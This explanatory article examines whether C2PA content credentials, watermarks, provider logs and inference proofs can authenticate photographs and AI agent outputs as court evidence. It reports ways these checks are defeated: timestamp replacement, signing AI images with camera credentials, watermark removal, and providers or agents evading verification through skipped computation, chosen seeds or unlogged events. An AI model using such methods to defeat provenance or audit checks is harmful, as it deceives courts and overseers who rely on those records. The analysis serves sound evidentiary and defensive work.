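When the injured driver's lawyer opens the photograph in a validator, the program hashes the file again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It then checks the signature and confirms that the signing certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list. If all three checks succeed, it displays the assertions. The lawyer now has evidence that the protected parts of the file have not changed since signing, but she is relying on the phone and its software for the statement that a camera took the picture.

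The AI generator follows the same steps on its provider's servers. Its first assertion is that a trained model created the image, and a second identifies the model. If the first driver submits the file as he downloaded it, any validator will show that the image is AI-generated. He is more likely to submit a screenshot, which has no manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that its design does not protect against complete removal of the manifest. Most uploads to websites also strip the manifest, usually without any intent to deceive.

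Since 2025, C2PA has run a conformance programme that certifies and lists claim generators, validators and certificate issuers. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, added security levels, so that a signing certificate can reflect how well a product protects its key. This matters because a provider keeps its key in a guarded data centre, while a phone's key is on a device that its owner can attack for as long as they like. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so this conclusion goes against the company's interest.

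C2PA gives the strongest assurance when an honest AI provider has labelled a picture as synthetic, but litigants usually want assurance that a photograph is real.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and provider logs

A watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. An encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder reads the pattern back. Meta's Pixel Seal, for example, hides 256 bits in an image. The decoder's output for an unmarked image should match about half of those bits by chance, so a tester might require 75 per cent, or 192 bits, to match before reporting a watermark. If each bit from an unmarked image were an independent coin toss, the chance of at least 192 matching would be about 2.5 × 10^-16.

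Detectors in use can go wrong in ways that this calculation leaves out. Google made its SynthID Detector, which looks for the company's own watermark, generally available in October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026). Within two weeks, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The politicians denied this, and Google updated the tool. Their denials do not prove that the tool was wrong. Some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without telling the user, as Young and colleagues point out, so a person can honestly deny using AI and be mistaken. Still, an expert who relies on a watermark should expect questions about this episode.

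Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. An attacker may also copy a watermark onto a genuine picture to make it look synthetic. Text is harder to mark than images, because paraphrasing weakens the signal and a short passage contains little of it.

A fingerprint leaves the file unchanged. The provider computes a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the picture and stores it in a database. Unlike an ordinary hash, a soft hash stays the same or nearly the same after cropping or compression. Different pictures can therefore share a fingerprint, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review any match. They consider fingerprints useful to forensic examiners but unable to give high-confidence results.

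Providers may also keep logs of what their systems generated, for which account and when. These logs stay on the provider's servers, so nobody can remove them by altering the file. If the first driver's picture came from a hosted service, a subpoena for his account's records could be more useful than any analysis of the pixels. But the provider may have deleted the log by then, and if he ran the model on his own computer, no provider would have a log.

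These methods can support one another. The NSA and allied agencies (2025) describe "durable" content credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint so that someone can recover a manifest after it is separated from the file.

### What the EU and California require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is AI-generated or manipulated. This duty applies as far as is technically feasible. People who use such systems to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Young and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date for the marking duty and put the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Masnick (2026), Anthropic decided to watermark the text its models write because of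 these rules.

California's AI Transparency Act covers cameras and websites as well as AI providers. The state was still amending it in January 2026, when Young and colleagues described this timetable:

| From | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Offer users a visible label; attach a hidden mark with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the date; give the public a detection tool |
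| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and display provenance data that follows recognised standards |
| January 2027 | Platforms that host AI systems | Do not knowingly offer a system that leaves its output unmarked |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

Neither law makes marked content admissible or unmarked content inadmissible, so their effect on evidence will be indirect. As more providers comply, examiners will find marks in more AI images, but a forger can still choose a system that adds none. Before the duties took effect, an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate watermarking in only 38 per cent of the image generators it surveyed.

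California's Act also calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible. Young and colleagues say beginners can remove visible marks and sophisticated attackers can remove even the best hidden ones. They also warn that the Act may lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata as provenance. A lawyer who sees a date on a social media page should therefore ask whether it came from a signed manifest or from a field that anyone could have edited.

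### The 2026 security analysis of C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is the most thorough outside examination of C2PA. It concludes that nobody should yet rely on the system for high-stakes uses, including legal evidence. Most of the researchers are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works for the NSA, which had endorsed content credentials a year earlier.

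The full study examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. It included the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers write down exactly what each party sends, receives and checks, then use software, in this case the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA), to search for every essentially different way the exchange could go. If CPSA finds an exchange in which the validator accepts a timestamp that the claim generator never had, the fault is in the design, and even a product that follows the specification perfectly can have it.

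Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals. Two come from the specification itself, under which validators should detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the protected parts of a file. The researchers added that the claim generator and the validator should agree on the timestamp, different validators should reach the same result, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable. They found that C2PA fails all five. Its developers could fairly reply that they never promised the three added goals, but a court would need at least the agreement on timestamps and the consistent results across validators.

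The timestamp in a content credential covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp service gives only the current time, so a replacement should make a picture look newer than it is. That could still mislead a court about whether a photograph of a pothole was taken before an accident.

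In October 2026, Buchanan demonstrated the opposite error by publishing an image of winning lottery numbers with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamp service had worked correctly, but the weakness was in the unprotected parts of the file, which version 2.4 still permits.

C2PA lets a claim generator leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly so that users can remove private details such as location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves its location data out of the hash. The researchers changed the location in a photograph from that phone, and a conforming validator displayed the false position without detecting the change. If the pedestrian used this model, her valid credential would not be evidence that she stood at the junction.

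**Revocation.** C2PA does not require validators to check whether an issuer has revoked a signing certificate. The stated reason is privacy, because the only method C2PA permits is to ask a server about one certificate, which can reveal what someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids them. The lack of a required check is their most damaging finding, because an attacker with a compromised key defeats the two promised goals and the three added ones.

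Widely used validators sometimes gave conflicting results about whether the same image was valid and whether AI had made it, so two opposing experts could each produce an official-looking result that contradicted the other's.

The content credentials on an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because certificates had expired. The file had not changed. Lawsuits often last longer than that credential did, and US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

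**Certification.** Conformance relied largely on companies' reports about their own products, and nobody examined the source code or tested how the products worked. The programme also set no security requirements for validators. The security levels in version 2.3 address the strength of signing systems, not these gaps.

C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but they don't list which. They say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They still attribute the main weaknesses to versions 2.2 through 2.4, so a lawyer cannot assume that a recent version has solved any of these problems.

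A valid C2PA credential should not settle a dispute, but the advice against using C2PA as legal evidence goes too far if it means that courts should ignore credentials. Judges admit eyewitness testimony, clock readings and copied files, all of which can be wrong, and Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine.

### Cameras that signed false pictures

In August 2025, Nikon released firmware that added content credentials to its Z6 III camera. Within about a week, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a composite that included a picture it should not have authenticated. The photographer Adam Horshack used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI image.

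Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image months later, one Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, which is what a judge would most need to know. Revocation can also hurt honest photographers, because the revoked certificate no longer supports genuine pictures signed under it.

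The problem extends beyond Nikon. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image with a valid credential from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security level C2PA currently defines. An opponent can cite that result against any photograph from such a phone. The result shows that forgery is possible, but not that the pedestrian had the skill or a reason to attempt it.

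Apple chose a different design for Reference Image, which it announced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the sensor signs the raw pixel data before the data leaves the hardware, using a private key that never leaves the sensor. The system also records an earliest and a latest time for the picture. Apple can revoke every image from a sensor whose output stops looking physically plausible. Users must switch the feature on, so most iPhone photographs will not have this protection. Gregory adds that Apple does not say in its technical paper whether the system can recognise a photograph of a screen.

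### Making a real picture look synthetic

Content credentials can also be used to discredit genuine photographs. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make synthetic content look real or real content look synthetic. Someone can make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, which will then add an accurate statement that AI modified the picture. A simple validator may display only "AI-modified". If the first driver did this to the pedestrian's photograph and circulated the result, people might dismiss the original too.

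The cryptographic signature in this case is genuine, so checking it more carefully won't help. It would be more useful to know which part of the picture changed and what it looked like before. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show the edited region and a thumbnail of the original. A judge who learned that AI had altered a patch of sky would have little reason to doubt the red light. The pedestrian's own file, still on her phone, would be even better evidence.

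The Microsoft team also studied whether manifests, watermarks and fingerprints work better together. They assumed that a provider had generated and signed the media on secure servers and stored a copy of each manifest, then listed the results that the three checks could give after various attacks and errors. They found 60 combinations. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 came down to two situations:

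- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches.
- The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

In both situations the match depends on an exact hash. In the second, the watermark is used only to find the right manifest. If a messaging app has compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the manifest, but the hash will no longer match. Young and colleagues would make such low-confidence results available to forensic examiners but not to the public. That is sensible for a social media feed, but a low-confidence result may still be useful in court, where an expert can explain the mismatch and the other side can question her.

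### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Ordinary validators check only the manifest, and watermark detectors check only the watermark. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested what happens when the manifest and watermark conflict. They generated 500 images with an AI model and added a Pixel Seal watermark to each. They signed one set of copies with a manifest that disclosed the use of AI, and another with a manifest that described only a human edit. The second manifest was misleading but valid, because C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that AI created an image.

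The researchers submitted the same image to the Content Credentials Verify website twice, once with each manifest. The site displayed the first copy as AI-generated and the second as edited by a person. It also warned that the issuer was unrecognised, because the team had used its own research certificate, but it did not detect the contradiction.

The team's remedy was to run both checks and compare them:

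| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | Neither method reveals anything | Evidence of AI, with no history to compare |
| **Valid manifest** | The manifest is the only signal | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI; contradictory if it does not |

This joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. The perfect score is limited evidence, because the team used one unusually robust watermark, controlled both the marking and the detection, and tested only still images. The 500 unmarked images came from the same AI model as the rest, and the test included no genuine photographs with camera credentials, which a court would most want the check not to flag.

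The experiment proves that a valid manifest and a valid watermark can contradict each other. When they do, somebody may have disguised an AI image, or a photographer may have used an AI tool on a small part of a real photo and then saved it in a program that recorded only that it was edited. The party offering the picture should have to explain which happened.

### An attempt to set legal thresholds

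Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, try to convert detection rates into legal standards. They generated 12,000 images, sound recordings and videos with AI, then altered them in six ways to see which marks survived. The table gives the share of marked items that each method detected, with thresholds set to flag one unmarked item in 1,000 by mistake.

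| Method | Unaltered | Compressed, cropped or re-encoded | Remade by another AI model | After deliberate watermark removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian Shading, the best single watermark | 99.3% | 86.2% | 67.1% | 24.3% |
| Combined system | 99.9% | 92.1% | 78.4% | 41.3% |

These figures show how little a missing mark can prove. If, before testing, there is an even chance that a picture came from one of the marked generators, and the combined system finds nothing, that chance falls to about 7 per cent when the picture has only been compressed or cropped. It falls only to 37 per cent when somebody may have tried to remove the watermark. A missing C2PA manifest on a re-encoded file leaves the chance at 50 per cent. These estimates do not cover generators that add no mark.

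The legal part of the framework is much weaker. The paper proposes that evidence should satisfy Rule 901 when its likelihood ratio is at least 10, meaning the result is at least ten times as probable if the item is authentic as if it is not. Rule 901 contains no such number. The experiment also probably didn't measure the right thing, because detecting an AI watermark is evidence that a picture is synthetic, not authentic.

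The proposed formula cannot reach its own threshold of 10. It weights the manifest at 0.60, the watermark at 0.30 and a cryptographic proof of which model produced the file at 0.10. An item with a perfect score on all three gets 1 − (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90), or 0.748. The paper divides this by the remainder, 0.252, so the highest possible ratio is about 3. The paper nevertheless reports that the combined system supports admissibility for all but the hardest attacks.

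The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The paper reports holding back 2,400 items for testing, but its main results refer to 2,000 for each of three media types. Outsiders must request the data to check this, although the paper elsewhere describes them as public. An expert might cite its detection rates with caution, but nobody should cite its legal thresholds.

### What a court can infer from a manifest

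| Result | Reasonable inference | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, from a camera | The protected parts have not changed since signing, and the signer had access to a key for that kind of device | That the scene was real, or that an unprotected time or location is right |
| Valid, from an AI provider | The provider's system generated or edited at least part of the file | That the edit affected anything important |
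| Invalid | The file, its certificate or the validator's trust list has a problem that needs an explanation | That anyone acted dishonestly |
| Missing | Nothing, without more information about where the file came from | That the file is genuine, or that it is fake |

A valid camera credential and the pedestrian's testimony that she took the photograph would probably be enough for a reasonable jury to find the photograph authentic. If the first driver then produced specific evidence of fabrication, the credential would be part of the response. Its value would depend on the phone's known weaknesses and on whether anyone had revoked the certificate.

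A valid credential from an AI provider can be stronger evidence because it usually works against the person offering the picture. If the first driver's green-light image still had one, the credential could satisfy the first step of draft Rule 901(c), which requires enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The driver could reply that he had used AI only to brighten a real photograph, but he should then have to produce the original.

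A content credential can fail validation for different reasons. A hash mismatch means the file has changed since signing, perhaps because a website compressed it. If the hash matches but the certificate has expired, the picture may still be exactly what the camera wrote. An examiner should report which check failed and try a second validator.

A missing manifest is the most common result and the easiest to misread. Epstein, in *C2PA and media authentication*, a guide from the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, says that it does not show a file to be authentic or free of AI. It also does not show that a file is inauthentic or made with AI, because most cameras add no credentials. Dashti argues that its absence cannot be fatal to evidence that victims and witnesses in conflict zones record on ordinary phones. The same applies to footage from a passing motorist's dashboard camera. A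 missing manifest is informative only when the file should have had one. If the pedestrian's phone signed every other picture she took that day, the other side can fairly ask why it did not sign this one.

Consumer apps make it easy to mistake a file's recorded history for proof that the file is real. Google Messages began displaying content credentials in September 2026. Sood (2026) stresses in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the feature shows a file's attached history and does not tell users whether the file is real or fake. A screenshot of that display is poor evidence because the other side cannot rerun the checks on it.

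The lawyer should preserve the original file and record which validator she used, its version and the date. She should not upload a confidential exhibit to a public checking website. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, reports that such services receive the whole file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. To avoid calling a live witness, she also needs a written certification from someone qualified to explain the signing process. The phone's digital signature is not enough, because Rule 902(13) requires a person to certify.

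## What provenance schemes would have to add

A recall of the module that stored the speed of 71 would give the first driver a specific reason to doubt that figure. Suppose the injured driver asks a garage to check for recalls. The garage's AI agent searches a recall database and reports, "I found no recalls for this module." A content credential on the report could show that the agent's provider signed it and that nobody has changed it since. It would not show which model wrote the sentence, what hidden instructions the model had, or what the database returned.

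| What the court needs | What current schemes supply | What is missing | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | The provider's name, and sometimes the model's | The settings, and proof that the named version ran | A signed run record, checked by attestation, a re-run or a mathematical proof |
| Full input | Sometimes a list of source files | Hidden instructions, retrieved documents and sensor files | A hash of every input, with sealed copies |
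| Tool calls and later edits | Edits by programs that choose to sign them | An agent's commands and the responses to them | The run record, compared with the other system's own log |
| Time | A timestamp that someone can replace | A time inside the signed data | One timestamp before signing and another after |
| Completeness | Nothing | A way to notice deleted, unlogged or unfavourable runs | An append-only log, and a second log that somebody else writes |
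| Validity for years | Certificates that expire, and optional revocation checks | Proof that the certificate was good at signing | Stored revocation data and regular renewal |
| A witness | A signing key | A person who can certify the process | A named custodian with a duty to keep the records |
| Error rate | Nothing | Tests on similar tasks | Independent tests of a frozen version |
| Access for the opponent | Free validators for the signature | The model, inputs, logs and test results | A retained version and supervised access to it |

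### A signed record of the run

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model from the configured agent, which adds instructions and tools, and from the process running on a particular server. One agent may run as thousands of processes at once. They also note that a model card, the developer's published description of a model, does not prove which model a company deployed. A useful record therefore identifies the model, the agent and the process separately.

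Software could create a run record for the recall check in five steps:

1. It gives the run a number and hashes the mechanic's question, the hidden instructions and every document or sensor file that it passes to the model.
2. It records the model version, the settings and the seed that controls the random choices.
3. It records each command with its details, such as the part number the agent searched for, and each response.
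4. It hashes the output, obtains a timestamp token for the whole record and adds the token to the record.
5. It signs the record and obtains a second token for the signature.

The two tokens address C2PA's problem with replaceable timestamps. The inner token shows that the signing happened after, say, 09:12:41, and the outer token shows that it happened before 09:12:43. Someone who replaced the outer token could lengthen the interval but not move its start. Golaszewski and colleagues also recommend putting timestamped statements inside the signed data.

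The details in the third step are easy to leave out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a draft internet standard for agents. The standard's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not its details. A log entry that reads "searched the recall database", without the part number, would be of little use to either driver.

A run record can be trusted only if the provider that signs it is honest. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This objection is serious if the provider is a defendant, or saved money by running a cheaper model than it advertised. It matters less in the junction case, because the provider has no interest in who wins, and courts regularly rely on records from businesses in that position. The court must still know whose key signed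 the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) observes that signatures become useful in practice only with established identities, trusted issuers and public records that others can monitor.

### Deleted entries and events that nobody logged

In a hash chain, the simplest append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If somebody deletes entry 40, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it. But the log's operator could hide the deletion by recomputing every later hash, so an outsider needs to hold checkpoints, which are copies of the latest hash taken at intervals.

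Larger logs use Merkle trees, which allow two kinds of short proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so people who hold checkpoints need to compare them.

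*Mandato* (2026) describes a log of this kind for AI agents. Its checkpoints would eventually carry timestamps from a provider with official EU status, so that EU law would presume their integrity. The paper also claims that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. That claim is too strong, because Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent never logs an event, its signatures and checkpoints look exactly as they would if the event had never happened. They also cite a test in which a hash chain over an agent's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

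The remedy is a second record that the agent's operator does not write. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four. Nobody should call the log complete until someone explains the difference, though the extra email does not prove misconduct by the agent, because a person may have used the same account.

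For the recall check, the database operator's log could confirm the search, and the provider's billing records could show how many times the garage ran the agent. The count matters because the garage might have run it five times and kept the one reassuring answer. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues assume that the second writer records events accurately, so the court has to examine that writer's log too.

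### Keeping a signature checkable for years

Because a signing certificate may expire before a case ends, a later examiner needs proof that the signature dates from a time when the certificate was valid. Long-term signature renewal supplies that proof as follows:

1. At signing, the custodian saves the certificate, the certificates of its issuers and a signed statement that nobody had revoked them.
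2. The custodian obtains a timestamp for the record and all of this material together.
3. Before that timestamp's own certificate expires, or its hash method becomes weak, the custodian obtains a new timestamp for the whole package, including the old one.
4. The custodian repeats the third step for as long as anyone may need the record.

The internet standard RFC 4998 has described this kind of renewal since 2007, so provenance schemes only need to adopt it. Renewal adds little overhead because one timestamp on the root of a tree can cover millions of records. The court must trust the timestamp services and the issuer's statement about revocation, and the custodian must not miss a renewal. Renewal would also protect honest photographers when a manufacturer revokes a certificate. If the manufacturer states when the key became unsafe, a photograph with a trusted timestamp from before that date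 can remain valid.

### Checking that the named model ran

In **hardware attestation**, a secure processor hashes the software as the server loads it. The processor signs that hash with a key from its manufacturer, and a checker compares the hash with the published value for the approved software. To connect the attestation to the recall check, the server must include the hash of the agent's output in the data the processor signs. Nobody can create a genuine attestation for a run that has already finished.

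The court must then trust the chip maker's keys and built-in software, as Song points out, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its timing or power use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the declared protection of the H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters most when a party to the case owns the server. Attestation also identifies the software but does not show that its output is right.

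**Re-running a retained model.** A re-run needs no special chip, but it does need the old model, the full input and the seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a test that allows for the rounding differences that make ordinary re-runs diverge:

1. The expert feeds the input and the recorded output into the retained model together, and obtains the model's score for every possible token at each position.
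2. The expert uses the seed to recreate the random numbers that the original software added to those scores.
3. At each position, the expert checks whether the recorded token has the highest total. If it does not, the expert measures the gap.
4. The expert averages the gaps and compares the result with the averages from runs known to be genuine.

Because the expert supplies the recorded text, one different token cannot change the rest of the answer. In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method's AUC for distinguishing the full model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers was above 0.999, meaning that the compressed model's batch would have the worse score in more than 999 of 1,000 random pairings. A small rise in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, was harder to detect in one model when the genuine runs came from two kinds of chip.

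The sentence about recalls is far shorter than 300 tokens. An expert could combine it with the agent's other answers from that day, but that would test the system's general behaviour rather than that sentence. Somebody who can choose the seed could also try 50 seeds and keep the most favourable answer, which would still pass the test. Software should therefore set the seed by a fixed rule, and the log should show every run.

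An opponent without the model can try a weaker test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes repeatedly asking a service the same everyday question and comparing its one-word answers with those of the model it claims to use. This could reveal that the service is now using a different model, but not which model it used on an earlier date.

**Sampled checks.** A provider can instead commit to the intermediate numbers from a run by putting them in a Merkle tree. A checker then asks to see a random sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives up some certainty to avoid proofs that take hundreds of seconds. It recommends the method for repeated audits, where a dishonest provider would eventually be caught, or for providers that face penalties. The method suits a regulator better than a court considering a single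 disputed output.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) keeps the extra work to about 1 per cent, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove the whole run correct and could create a false sense of security. *VeriLLM* (2025) spreads the checking among several parties, so the court must trust that they did not collude. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a provider could also defeat some checks on internal numbers by writing the answer itself, running it through the model and submitting the resulting numbers. These would match the text even though the model never chose the words.

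A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider keep parts of a calculation secret while proving that it carried the calculation out. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's parameters and hidden instructions. After a run, the provider generates a proof that the committed model could produce this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment.

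A 2024 system called zkLLM could probably produce such a proof for a 2,000-token answer in about 13 minutes. Older estimates made such proofs look impractical for long answers. Karvonen and colleagues repeat one of about 18 days for the same system and answer length. It multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, as if 803 seconds were the time for one token. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, or 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 803 seconds would cover about 2,000 tokens, so the 18-day estimate is probably about 2,000 times too high.

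Newer systems are faster. *Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, but it does not yet keep the model secret. *Sable* reports a figure of 0.56 for FlashProve, which does keep the model secret. That figure counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. At that rate, a model using 20 billion parameters per token would need about 11 seconds of proving time for 1,000 tokens.

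Song's separate system, FlashProve-Next, works with the ordinary software that providers use and proves only random samples of each run. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work every time and still pass. If a provider skips at least half, each sample has at least an even chance of exposing it. With 105 samples, the chance of escaping is at most 1 in 2^105, and 2^64 attempts raise that to only about 1 in 2^41. The system takes 105 samples in each of three groups. Lowering the limit on skipped work from a half to a tenth requires 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times the proving work.

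| Method | Reported cost | Reported strength | What the court must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run (Karvonen and colleagues) | Nothing extra for the provider; one pass through the model for the checker | AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit copy after 300 tokens | The retained model, saved input and seed |
| Sampled check (*TensorCommitments*) | 0.97% extra for the provider and 0.12% for the checker, on a 10-second run | Does not prove the whole run | That the samples would expose the kind of cheating at issue |
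| Several checkers (*VeriLLM*) | 0.78% of the model's running time | Misses under 0.01% of cheating with 1% sampling, and 1.6% with 0.2% sampling | That the checkers did not collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Song) | 450 seconds on one graphics chip, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters; about 10 milliseconds to check | Catches large substitutions; small ones may pass | The mathematics, and that the committed model is the one described |

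Song has not yet finished proving that the version behind the 450-second figure keeps everything secret. Proving every answer would cost too much, but the cost may be acceptable for one important exhibit, since a few minutes of computing costs less than an hour of an expert's time. The provider must have committed to the model before the dispute and kept the input. A proof of an answer also doesn't show when the model ran, because the provider could carry out the same calculation later.

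These proofs don't cover most of what matters about the recall check. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove only a single model run, not the rest of an agent's work, so a provider could invent a tool's response. A proof that keeps the agent's instructions secret can also hide why its answer was misleading. If the garage told the agent to ignore recalls more than five years old, the proof would confirm only that the agent followed its instructions. A retained model, a re-run and an order to disclose the instructions would serve the court better.

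### Six months of logs and six years of litigation

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, but not others, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, such as face recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

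Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives six months as the minimum time providers must keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control, and data protection law can change the period.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Minimum retention of AI Act logs | 6 months |
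| Usual time limit for a personal injury claim in England | 3 years |
| Time limit for the EU's AI Office to impose a fine | 5 years after the infringement ends |
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, from crash to verdict | More than 6 years |
| *State v. Dabate*, from killing to the state supreme court's decision | About 10 years |
| AI Act technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |

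The last figure comes from Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, which cites Article 18 of the Act. Under these periods, a court could have a full description of how a system worked but no record of what it did in the case. However, six months is a minimum, and the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose. An injured person could argue that logs from a system whose decisions lead to lawsuits should be kept at least as long as the time limit for suing. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but that helps only if the company hasn't already deleted the data.

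The required content is also limited. For remote face recognition, the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The list does not include the software version, the settings, the other candidates or searches that found nobody, all of which a defence lawyer would want. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in late August 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues.

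A chatbot's speed estimate, a motor insurer's repair estimate and the garage's recall check would probably fall outside the high-risk categories. The separate duty to mark AI-generated content has applied since 2 December 2026 even to systems already on the market before August, but a mark doesn't preserve the prompt or the model. Sending a preservation letter promptly is therefore still the main protection for somebody who needs these records.

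### A minimum evidence record

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes recording a minimum set of fields at each stage from source data to action. For the garage's recall check, the following record, whose details are invented, would give both sides enough information to examine the answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 88,214, signed between 09:12:41 and 09:12:43 on 10 November |
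| Output | "I found no recalls for this module", with its SHA-256 value |
| Model | Exact version, and a hash of its parameters |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, software version and type of chip |
| Request | The mechanic's full question, including the part number |
| Hidden instructions | Full text of version 14, including "Ignore recalls more than five years old" |
| Documents and sensor files | Photograph of the module's label, its hash, and any signature from the camera |
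| Tool calls | Database query at 09:12:38, with the part number and the full response |
| Later edits | A mechanic copied the sentence into a letter at 10:05 without changing it |
| Other runs | One at 09:10, which ended in an error before producing an answer |
| Log position | Entry number, inclusion proof and a checkpoint from an outside holder |
| Tests | Of 200 modules with known recalls from the past five years, this version missed 6 |
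| Custodian and access | Who holds the record and the model, until when, and how an opponent's expert can use them |

The test counts missed recalls because the disputed answer is that there were none. A general accuracy figure would also count false reports of recalls, an error that an answer of "no recalls" cannot contain.

Three people should certify this record, because none of them knows all of it first-hand.

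| Signer and sentence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| **Provider's engineer:** "I have maintained the system that logs agent runs for four years." | The signer's qualifications |
| "The system wrote the record in Annex A automatically during run 88,214. The record matches the checkpoint that an outside service took that day." | Integrity since the checkpoint |
| "On 1 December I tested 2,140 tokens of the agent's output from 10 November against the retained version. The score was within the range for 100 runs known to be genuine." | Model version and settings |
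| "The logging process produces an accurate result, which is a copy of what the agent received, sent and wrote." | Accuracy of the log, in the words of Rule 902(13) |
| "I do not certify that the agent's answer is correct." | The limit of the certificate |
| **Garage manager:** "Annex B contains all the instructions I gave the agent. I have searched our account and found only the two runs in Annex A." | Full input, and completeness as far as the manager can know it |
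| **Database operator's records manager:** "Our server's log shows that it received the query in Annex C at 09:12:38 and returned the response shown there." | An independent record of the search |
| **Each signer:** "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct." | The formal requirement for an unsworn declaration |

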